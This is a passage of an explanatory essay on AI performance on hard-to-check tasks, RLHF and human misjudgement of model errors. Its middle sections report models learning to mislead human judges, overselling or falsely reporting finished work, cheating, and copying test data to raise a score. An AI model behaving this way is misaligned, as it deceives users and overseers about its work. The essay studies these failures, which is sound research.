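Patiiuk observed that a model's code looks clumsy to a programmer, while its answers about law, health and people look impressive. Many programmers would now say the reverse. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports a 2026 remark by Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, that two groups are talking past each other about AI. One group has tried the free version of ChatGPT, or its voice mode, and remembers the silly mistakes. The other group, which is most impressed by models' code, pays for the latest models and uses them for professional work through coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, which can restructure a whole code base in an hour.

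Karpathy's remark shows that "code looks bad and advice looks good" no longer safely describes what users in general experience, if it ever did. But his two groups use different models, so the remark doesn't compare one model's code with that model's advice.

Patiiuk's complaint still holds for the qualities of code that tests don't measure. A program can check the syntax he praised, but not the elegance he found lacking. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a similar problem with agents from early 2025 working on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects could not have used as it stood, because of thin tests, poor formatting or low general quality. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), many changes that passed a popular coding benchmark's automated tests fell short of the standards of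 the people who maintain the software. METR doesn't conclude that the agents are incapable of better work, and thinks more human feedback or better prompting might help.

The worry about missed errors also still holds, because it never depended on code looking bad. A programmer who runs the model's code all day has good reason to admire it. She has no such reason to admire the letters it writes, and a sceptic has none to scorn them.

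### Work that people have to judge

Measuring a model without an answer key means paying people to read what it writes, so there are fewer results and most are harder to interpret. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For each task, an expert in the field ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional, according to Epoch AI. *GDPval* (2025) reports that the experts also consider structure, style and relevance, so their rankings reflect more than correctness.

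Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest when OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. Experts rated its work as at least as good as the professional's 47.6 per cent of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Results varied widely by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives the same model a win rate of 48 per cent on PowerPoint presentations but only 14 per cent on plain text, where GPT-5 scored 22 per cent. This could mean that those models were weak at writing, which is hard to score automatically. It could also mean that the plain-text tasks were harder, or that experts favoured attractive slides. Developers have since replaced both models, so the figures don't show how well current ones write.

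The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, provides more recent figures. It covers 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields including architecture, graphic design, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 16.1 per cent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent when the index began eight months earlier.

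The gap between 16 per cent here and 100 per cent in accounting could have causes other than how hard the work is to check. Animation and architecture call for specialised tools and a good eye for images, which would be difficult for a language model even with a perfect scoring program. The projects are also longer than Mercor's simplified tasks. Neither benchmark tests personal advice, such as what to do after falling out with a sister. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and one other, and warn that their tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A professional's job includes working out what the client needs, so even high scores wouldn't show how well a model does the whole job.

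A test of research judgment comes closer to isolating the skill in question, because it requires no drawing or unusual software, only a view about which idea is better. Baig, Joren and Benton asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, and built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 such comparisons. A model must pick the proposal that the experts preferred. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. Experienced researchers score an estimated 77 per cent, while leading models range from about 41 to 60 per cent, with Fable 5 the highest.

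With 92 comparisons, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the best model may be only slightly better than chance or close to the experts. The benchmark also treats the experts' preference as the right answer, so a model that spotted a good idea the experts had overlooked would lose marks. According to Anthropic's account, people often disagree about proposals, so the researchers looked for cases where people agreed.

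Greenblatt reached a similar view while trying to automate his own research projects. He found that the biggest obstacle was poor judgment: models made somewhat bad choices or rated things as good when they weren't. He thinks they have bad taste in many fields, especially those where reinforcement learning is difficult, and that their taste is improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. One person's experience and a small benchmark are thin evidence, but they agree, so a real weakness in research judgment is more likely than not. Better measurements may come from the three benchmarks in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which cover the kind of argument found in philosophy and speculation about AI's future, where practical feedback is rare.

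### Does skill at maths carry over?

A model might learn to think carefully by doing maths and then think carefully about the sister. Greenblatt doubts that taste currently carries over well from one field to another. Several experiments have tested whether other abilities carry over.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models that did well at maths and found that in most of them the gains had not carried over to other tasks. The training method seemed to matter most, so they trained copies of one model on the same maths problems in two ways. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, and another learned by RLVR. The RLVR copy's programming score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent. On four tests of skills such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage, its average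 rose from 45.7 to 53.2 per cent, while the averages of the imitating copies fell below 30 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues drew on the same collection of maths problems a year later and found a less regular pattern. They trained one model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and one from Google's Gemma family. These are some of their scores before and after RLVR on maths, in per cent:

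| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
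| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Training on the same maths problems made Qwen better at common sense about time and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because RLVR mostly changes which strategies a model tends to use. Training on maths would make the strategies that work for maths more common everywhere, which helps on tasks that need them and hurts on tasks that need something else. They compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 solutions per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared among the original model's 16.

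A strategy can also fail to carry over to a harder version of the same puzzle. Pang and Wang gave a small model the code of a function that transforms a string of digits, together with an output, and asked for several inputs that would produce it. For example, if the function replaced each digit with its remainder after division by five, a 3 in the output could have come from a 3 or an 8. After training, the model solved about 90 per cent of such puzzles, even with functions it had not seen, and it usually worked backwards from the output step by step. Its accuracy fell to 6 per cent on functions whose output differed in length from the input. It often stopped working backwards and tried one combination of digits after another until it ran out of space. This drop was partly due to the choice of training puzzles, since adding puzzles with only one solution made the model work backwards almost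 twice as often on the harder versions and raised its accuracy there substantially.

All these tests have answer keys, so they show how skill transfers from one checkable task to another. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also looked at open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 requests each with the same training method, varying the kind of request and the source of the score. In one conversation test, an AI judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model.

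| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Replies the AI judge preferred (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Maths problems, scored by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Chat requests, scored by a preference model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training a model on maths also improved its conversation. This was probably not just because it learned the chat format, since a copy trained to imitate 5,000 chat conversations scored only 2.6 per cent. But the gain levelled off at about half of what chat training achieved. A model of the same size, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, did no better, scoring 30.3 per cent.

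The maths results fit poorly with a strict reading of verifier's law. The copy trained on chat did almost as well at maths as the copy trained on maths, even though its training used no answer key. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good preference model may have learned something about correctness. Training on a program's scores still gave an edge on the hardest competition problems, where the maths copy scored 14.3 per cent and the chat copy 11.7.

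The conversation column needs more caution because no person checked whether the replies were right or helped anyone. Training rewarded the chat copy for replies that one AI model rated highly, and another AI model judged the results, so the higher score might partly reflect preferences that the two models share. With a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the scores fell to 8.9 per cent for the maths copy and 21.9 per cent for the chat copy, but the chat copy still scored higher. The experiment is good evidence that training on checkable answers improves conversation less than training on conversation does, at least as AI judges rate it.

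### Progress that a pass mark hides

Even where models do badly at hard-to-check work, they may be improving in ways users don't see. One researcher gave 12 OpenAI models, released over about three years, three attempts each at the same task. The models had to reproduce an experiment in which a small neural network identifies a handwritten digit after seeing only six of its pixels. Two players choose which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each uses a search program to plan its moves.

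When each attempt was graded only as a pass or fail, nearly all of them failed until GPT-5, when the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The researcher also listed 14 requirements for a correct version, and models had been meeting more of them since GPT-3.5. Some failed attempts were very close. In one, a missing minus sign turned the player who was supposed to lie into a helpful partner. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

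The researcher argues that in 2023, training on this task with an automatic score would have looked impossible, because the attempts were so poor that their scores would hardly have differed. RLVR has the same difficulty when all 16 answers to a problem are wrong. A task can therefore seem hard to check partly because models are still bad at it. Something similar may be happening in the Remote Labor Index, where a design that is almost good enough for a client gets the same score as a blank page.

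This was a single task, and one person wrote the list of requirements. The task is also mostly code and has a correct version that anyone can run, so it was easier to check than it looked. Someone could write 14 requirements for a letter to a sister, such as apologising early and not mentioning their mother, but a letter that met all of them could still get a cold reply.

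## Does training on human approval teach models to look right?

For replies like the letter to the sister, developers rely on RLHF, which rewards a model for answers people approve of. But people sometimes approve of bad answers, and training then rewards whatever made those answers look good. Over many rounds, this could make a model's errors harder to notice, so the user's detection rate would already be lower when she asked her first question.

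### Two ways to win approval

If a rater approves every answer in which she notices no error, her approval rate is the same as the apparent success rate in the user's tally, 1 − (1 − p)d, where p is the model's accuracy and d is now the rater's detection rate. Training pushes the approval rate up. A model can raise it by being right more often, which raises p, or by making errors that the rater is less likely to notice, which lowers d. Raising accuracy by one percentage point adds d points of approval, while lowering the detection rate by one point adds 1 − p points. Lowering the detection rate therefore raises approval more than an equal gain in accuracy whenever the model's error rate is higher than the rater's detection rate.

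With the same made-up rates as before, the two kinds of work come out very differently:

| | Code (p = 90%, d = 95%) | Advice (p = 70%, d = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval now | 90.5% | 97% |
| Approval if accuracy rises by one point | 91.45% | 97.1% |
| Approval if detection falls by one point | 90.6% | 97.3% |

For code, a point of accuracy is worth more than nine times as much as a point of concealment, but for advice it is worth a third as much.

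Better advice and more appealing prose may not be equally easy to produce, so it also matters which improvement turns up more often during training. Suppose the model writes 16 letters to the sister and the preference model approves eight. Two of the eight give better advice than usual, and the other six give the usual bad advice in warmer, more confident prose. Training makes all eight more likely by the same amount, so three quarters of the reinforcement goes to the change in prose. This can happen without anyone, including the model, intending to deceive.

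One weak point in the argument is that it assumes raters' mistakes follow patterns. If raters missed errors purely at random, no way of writing would help an error get past them, and the model would have nothing to learn from their mistakes. But the mistakes do seem to follow patterns. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite findings that people approve flawed answers when they are assertive, long or flattering.

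The argument's other weak point is that being right is often the easiest way to look right. Yin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a preference model's scores, and it got better at maths even though the training used no answer key. So the argument applies only where looking right is easier than being right, and experiments are needed to show how often that happens in real training.

### A test with human raters

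Wen and colleagues ran the first well-known test of whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at misleading people. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

The first experiment used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, and the model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34. The researchers started with two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and compared their answers before and after reinforcement learning.

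For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the set. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

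They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code. Judges had three minutes for a reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, reward from judgments of similar arguments | Reading, reward from general votes | Programming |
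|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of answers approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Implied detection rate before | 59.0% | 53.3% | 70.4% |
| Implied detection rate after | 34.9% | 29.8% | 52.1% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people approved, rose by 24.1 percentage points in reading (with the first kind of reward) and by 18.3 points in programming.

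Between 71 and 90 per cent of judges, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model was trained than before, even though they spent at least as long checking its work. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading-comprehension questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, against 540).

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The programming model learned to write tangled, hard-to-read code, so judges relied more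 on their own few tests. One such program passed all of its judge's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. Before training, the model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but failed the first test its judge tried.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the damage, as the argument predicts. The researchers note that they tested only two kinds of task and didn't compare judges of different ability.

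### What went wrong in the reading test

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran this work because they wanted to build on it. They got the same pattern in training, with rising reward and no gain in accuracy, but each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. Even the published starting model, which had not gone through RLHF, answered B to 88.5 per cent of the questions. They went through the code to find out why and published the results in 2026 in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts).

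The main fault was that the model was seldom given the part of the story it needed. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (words or word fragments), although passages averaged about 5,000 and the model could process about 4,000. The reviewers used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated the shortened one insufficient to settle the question in about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples.

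The reward model had even less information. It was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Since the model being trained usually didn't have enough information to determine the answer either, training could improve little except how persuasive its arguments were.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent, where guessing would score 50. In the original study, it had gone from about 52 to about 50.

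They concluded that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, but their follow-up test complicates this. They kept the newer model and the reasoning step but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is strong evidence that the full stories produced the gain. But they define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and accuracy didn't fall, so by that definition the reward hacking was already gone. The short stories therefore weren't enough to cause it without the older model or the older way of prompting. Their definition is also narrower than the original one from Wen and colleagues, who looked for approval rising faster than accuracy, which can happen while accuracy stays flat.

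Chandna and colleagues had a small academic budget, and each run needed eight specialised processors for about three days, so they did not repeat the study with human judges, the reading test with the other reward model, or the programming test with repairs. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming test. The code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

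The reviewers still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They consider this clearly true in theory and say it has happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' reactions. But paid raters differ from users, and the reviewers doubt that the original study shows how much ordinary training on paid raters' judgments has this effect.

Wen and colleagues answered that they had left the text out by design. They argued that a rater with limited time can't check every answer against a long article, and that many companies can't afford to train models on long texts. The first point is a fair reason to give the reward model less information than the answering model has. But it doesn't explain why the reward model was given none of the story, when the study's own judges had it in front of them for three minutes. The published paper describes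 its training as standard practice and doesn't mention the cuts.

The measurements with people still stand. Those particular models did fool those particular judges more often after training. But the reading test no longer supports the claim that a sensibly built RLHF system would do the same. The programming result is more reliable because the model received most of the problems in full. However, the model's reward came from running two easy tests, so the result is evidence about weak automatic checks as much as about human approval.

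The two versions of the reading test also fit the argument fairly well. The model learned to be right when it could find the answer in the story, because that was the easiest way to win approval, and learned to sound right when it couldn't. Only a careless developer would withhold the story from a reading model, but a similar problem arises with the letter to the sister even if nobody makes a mistake, because neither the model nor a rater comparing two drafts gets more than one side of the quarrel. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that the faulty experiment might represent advice better than it represents reading questions.

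### Apparent-success-seeking

Both studies used small models that are now old. The fullest account of similar behaviour in much stronger models is Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), which draws on his use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects. He writes that the models oversold their work, skipped the harder parts and reported that they had finished. He thought the appearance of their work was improving faster than its quality, especially where quality was hard to check. He would think a project was going well and later find that much less had been done.

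In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code so that its tasks could be interrupted partway through. The model added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it answered that it hadn't.

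That pattern came up repeatedly. One model wrote a set of questions meant to take several steps to answer, but the wording gave away one of the steps. When asked for examples, it showed a neat sample without mentioning the flaw, which it pointed out at once when asked whether there were any problems. Another model ran a script to set up some new computers, got error messages and reported that the job was done. Greenblatt almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a job badly. On some very hard tasks with no clean automatic score, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

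He calls this tendency *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that the model makes its work look successful whether or not it is. He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, along with something like motivated reasoning, rather than from a secret plan or an intent to sabotage. He says the models also hardly seem to try on conceptual work and writing, which a program can't usefully score. He treats this as a separate problem and thinks its causes are partly different.

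His main explanation is that reinforcement learning scores hard-to-check tasks poorly. Suppose a task has ten parts, and the scorer would notice if the tenth crashed but can't easily tell whether it was done well. A model that tries the tenth part and fails loses marks, while one that skips it and writes a confident summary may lose none. This is the same argument as the one about approval, but the scorer could just as easily be a program or another model, so replacing human raters wouldn't necessarily help. A second model reviewing the work often catches such faults, but the persuasive write-up can mislead it too.

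Greenblatt infers this cause from how the models behave, without direct evidence of how Anthropic scored such tasks. Some of what he saw may have simpler causes. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text, perhaps because it had been penalized in training for running out. Opus 4.6 had five times as much room and left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, and he attributes most of that improvement to the extra room. In many of his examples, he can't tell whether the model was covering up a failure or hadn't understood the task.

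He is also one user with unusual habits. He often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on projects near the limit of their ability, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this. Others had told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was also less competent at loosely specified tasks. Another programmer makes a similar complaint in the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describing how Opus 4.6 breaks a test several times a week and then claims, usually without checking, that the test was already failing.

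### Is it misalignment?

An employee of an AI company, who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned", objected in the comments to the tone of Greenblatt's post more than to its facts. After reading it, the employee thought the behaviour was more common than they had previously believed. But the employee thinks current models don't do the worse things researchers had feared from models this capable, such as strategically undermining their own training or pursuing harmful goals across many situations, and that they generally admit to mistakes when asked directly. On this view, Greenblatt had found bad habits, which are easier to detect and measure than a model working against its developers.

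Greenblatt agreed with much of this, but he was less sure that no model reasons about how to please whatever is scoring it. He thought some OpenAI models had done so. The employee conceded that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview had in rare cases taken steps to conceal their mistakes, and said Anthropic's passage reporting this was terrifying to read. The employee did not believe the finished model still did it.

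Whether a model hides an error by habit or by plan makes little difference to a user judging its answer, because she misses the error either way. The model's willingness to admit errors when asked is more useful to her. A programmer who asks "did you do everything I asked?" may learn in a moment what would have taken her an hour to find. The user with the silent sister can ask whether the letter is good advice, but the model can't predict how the sister will react, so it has no known fault to admit.

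### The forecasts and what has happened since

Greenblatt estimated about a 70 per cent chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using models, and about a 45 per cent chance that it would virtually disappear. Both forecasts are for work like his own and allow for the tasks getting harder as models improve. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree and checking the work may take nearly as much effort as doing it.

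Commercial pressure is one reason for the difference. A company loses customers if its coding agent keeps reporting that broken programs work, so it has good reason to fix that and less reason to fix faults that customers don't notice. Greenblatt cares about the harder cases partly because developers may come to rely on AI for AI safety research.

The forecasts run until April 2027, but the early signs for programming are good. One commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* had heard from a company that supplies Anthropic with training tasks that Anthropic had introduced rules to prevent some of these behaviours at least a month before the post. The same commenter found that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, was better at finishing its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's pre-release tests, says the model fails to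 report flawed code much less often than any earlier Claude model. Digital Applied (2026), citing the report on Claude Fable 5, says that model wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6 per cent of cases, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports more mixed results. The model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false if it judges the harm to be low. On factual questions answered from memory, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

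Greenblatt had already warned against taking such reports at face value. Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had led him to expect well-behaved models, and he suspects that the company improves its models on the tests it has, which may not cover work like his. Anthropic describes its four tests of diligence in Opus 4.8 as relatively simple and short, and so less predictive of the long tasks where these failures are most likely. Anthropic also found signs that Opus 4.8 was reasoning about how its answers would be graded. This seemed to affect its behaviour only modestly, but a model that can predict what a grader will notice could do better on a test of honesty than in ordinary use.

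A small experiment by an independent developer suggests that the habit varies widely between models. The developer gave each of four models a spam filter that scored about 75 per cent on a set of test messages, and asked for about ten new example messages to improve it. Copying the test messages would raise the score without improving the filter. In 20 attempts each, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied one outright, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 11 attempts and Qwen3-coder in 15. Gemini disclosed the copying twice and Qwen never did. When the developer objected, both models sometimes copied again. The experiment covered only one task and didn't use the newest models, but some widely used models cheated on quite ordinary work.

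The developer could catch the copying by comparing two lists of messages, and Anthropic can compare a summary with the code it describes. Greenblatt's forecast about very hard-to-check work is still untested because a tester would first need to know which of the model's confident answers were wrong.

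## Can people tell when a model is wrong?

Researchers can measure how often people believe a model's errors by using questions whose answers the researchers already know. A user may be good at judging a model's overall accuracy but bad at judging single answers. If she gives every answer an 80 per cent chance of being right, and the model is right 80 per cent of the time, her calibration is perfect but she can't tell which answers to reject. Another user might rank every right answer above every wrong one and still trust them all too much. The ability to rank answers correctly, called *discrimination*, matters more than calibration for the detection rate, because nobody can catch errors that look just like correct answers.

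### The user's confidence and the model's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both abilities in 301 people. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For the exam questions, the researchers took the model's confidence to be the probability it gave to its chosen letter (A, B, C or D) being the next piece of text. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

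The model then wrote an explanation of its answer. Participants read the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands. If people gave a group of answers about 95 per cent and only 60 per cent were right, the error for that band was 35 points. The calibration error was the average over all the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. To measure discrimination, the researchers calculated how often a right answer got a higher estimate than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

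| | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: people | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 78% | 59% |

On the exam questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much. UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, quotes Steyvers as calling the difference between the model's calibration and the user's the "calibration gap". The gap was small for trivia questions, but people were as bad at telling right answers from wrong ones as they were on the exam questions.

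Some of the excess trust may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose many that the models were unsure about, so the small GPT-4o got only 63 per cent of the trivia questions right, compared with 85 per cent of the larger sample they came from. A participant who expected 85 per cent would have been right about ordinary trivia but looked overconfident in the experiment. The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor discrimination, because someone who expects too much of every answer can still judge which ones are more likely to be right.

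The participants knew little about the exam subjects themselves. When they answered the questions after reading the model's answers, they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, their own answers were right 33 per cent of the time and the model's were right 39 per cent of the time. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers in it, though they may not have been experts.

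In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, short ones had about 30, and the rest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer. But discrimination was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, so the extra text made people more confident without helping them spot errors.

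Participants did take notice of uncertain wording in explanations, so the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's real confidence. For GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was then 15 points and their discrimination was 69 per cent. The researchers had picked the cut-offs for "unsure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data, but discrimination still averaged 65 per cent across all the cut-offs they tried. However, participants' own answers to the questions did not improve. They now knew which answers were shaky but had nothing better to replace them with. The user with the silent sister might be in the same position if her model's response expressed uncertainty about the letter.

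### Guessing where a model will succeed

People also form expectations about answers they haven't seen. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about other people's grammar and so seems likely to be good at constructing sentences. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the pattern of such inferences the *human generalization function*, which describes how seeing a model answer one question changes a person's belief that it would get another right.

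Researchers asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks, which included law, arithmetic and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model called BERT to find pairs where they would. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate 46 per cent of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32 per cent of the time after seeing a right one. If failures affect people's estimates more than successes do, people have little reason to lower their expectations in subjects where they seldom notice failures.

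These inferences work better for people than for models. After seeing Llama 2 correctly identify what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, people grew more confident that it could pick out the clearly immoral act in a pair of one-line stories. Llama 2 got this wrong when given one story in which the narrator stabs a man and another in which he takes games away from his son for skipping school.

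A stronger model can give users a larger share of wrong answers if they misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user sees the first model's limits, gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. She then sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, gives it all her maths and gets wrong answers to the single-variable questions.

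Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 came first when the scoring represented a user who would hand over any question with a better than even chance of success. It came last when the user wanted 99 per cent certainty, because its mistakes tended to fall on questions people expected it to get right. That last place is weak evidence, since GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, and the expectations came from BERT's predictions, not from people who had used GPT-4. The calculus example shows that the reversal can happen, but these scores don't show that it is large or common, least of all for current models.

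More recent evidence also suggests that people are poor at guessing which questions are hard for a model. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six obscure factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Perceived difficulty was a better predictor of whether they accepted an answer than the answer's correctness was. But participants gave their opinion of the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer.

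Telling people where a system tends to fail may help them spot its errors. A review of research on hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs, found that such descriptions had helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. General warnings did much less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes one trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students used its advice on diagnoses.

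### Confident and friendly wording

A model can produce a phrase such as "I'm certain" whether or not its answer is right, and the phrase can persuade people in several languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and express a degree of certainty. They then recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. These participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves.

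| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The risk in the last row is the product of the other two rows. GPT-4o hedged most of its answers in Japanese, but Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more readily in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is ordinary politeness in Japanese and conveys less doubt. The risk is only an estimate, since it combines errors on exam questions with choices about geography, and no participant saw a whole answer. It may also be too low for ordinary use, because models seldom say how sure they are unless asked, and people relied on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones.

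Conversational style can have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found this information more credible when the assistant's style was more conversational.

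Some participants could also check the claim by pressing a button, and others had to press it before going on. The rest saw only a small warning icon, or nothing. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice pressed it, and they may have been more doubtful to begin with, but that can't explain the lower trust among people who had to press it. Because the assistant was wrong every time, any loss of trust was an improvement. The experiment therefore shows that checking made people more sceptical of false claims, but not that it made them better at telling true claims from false ones.

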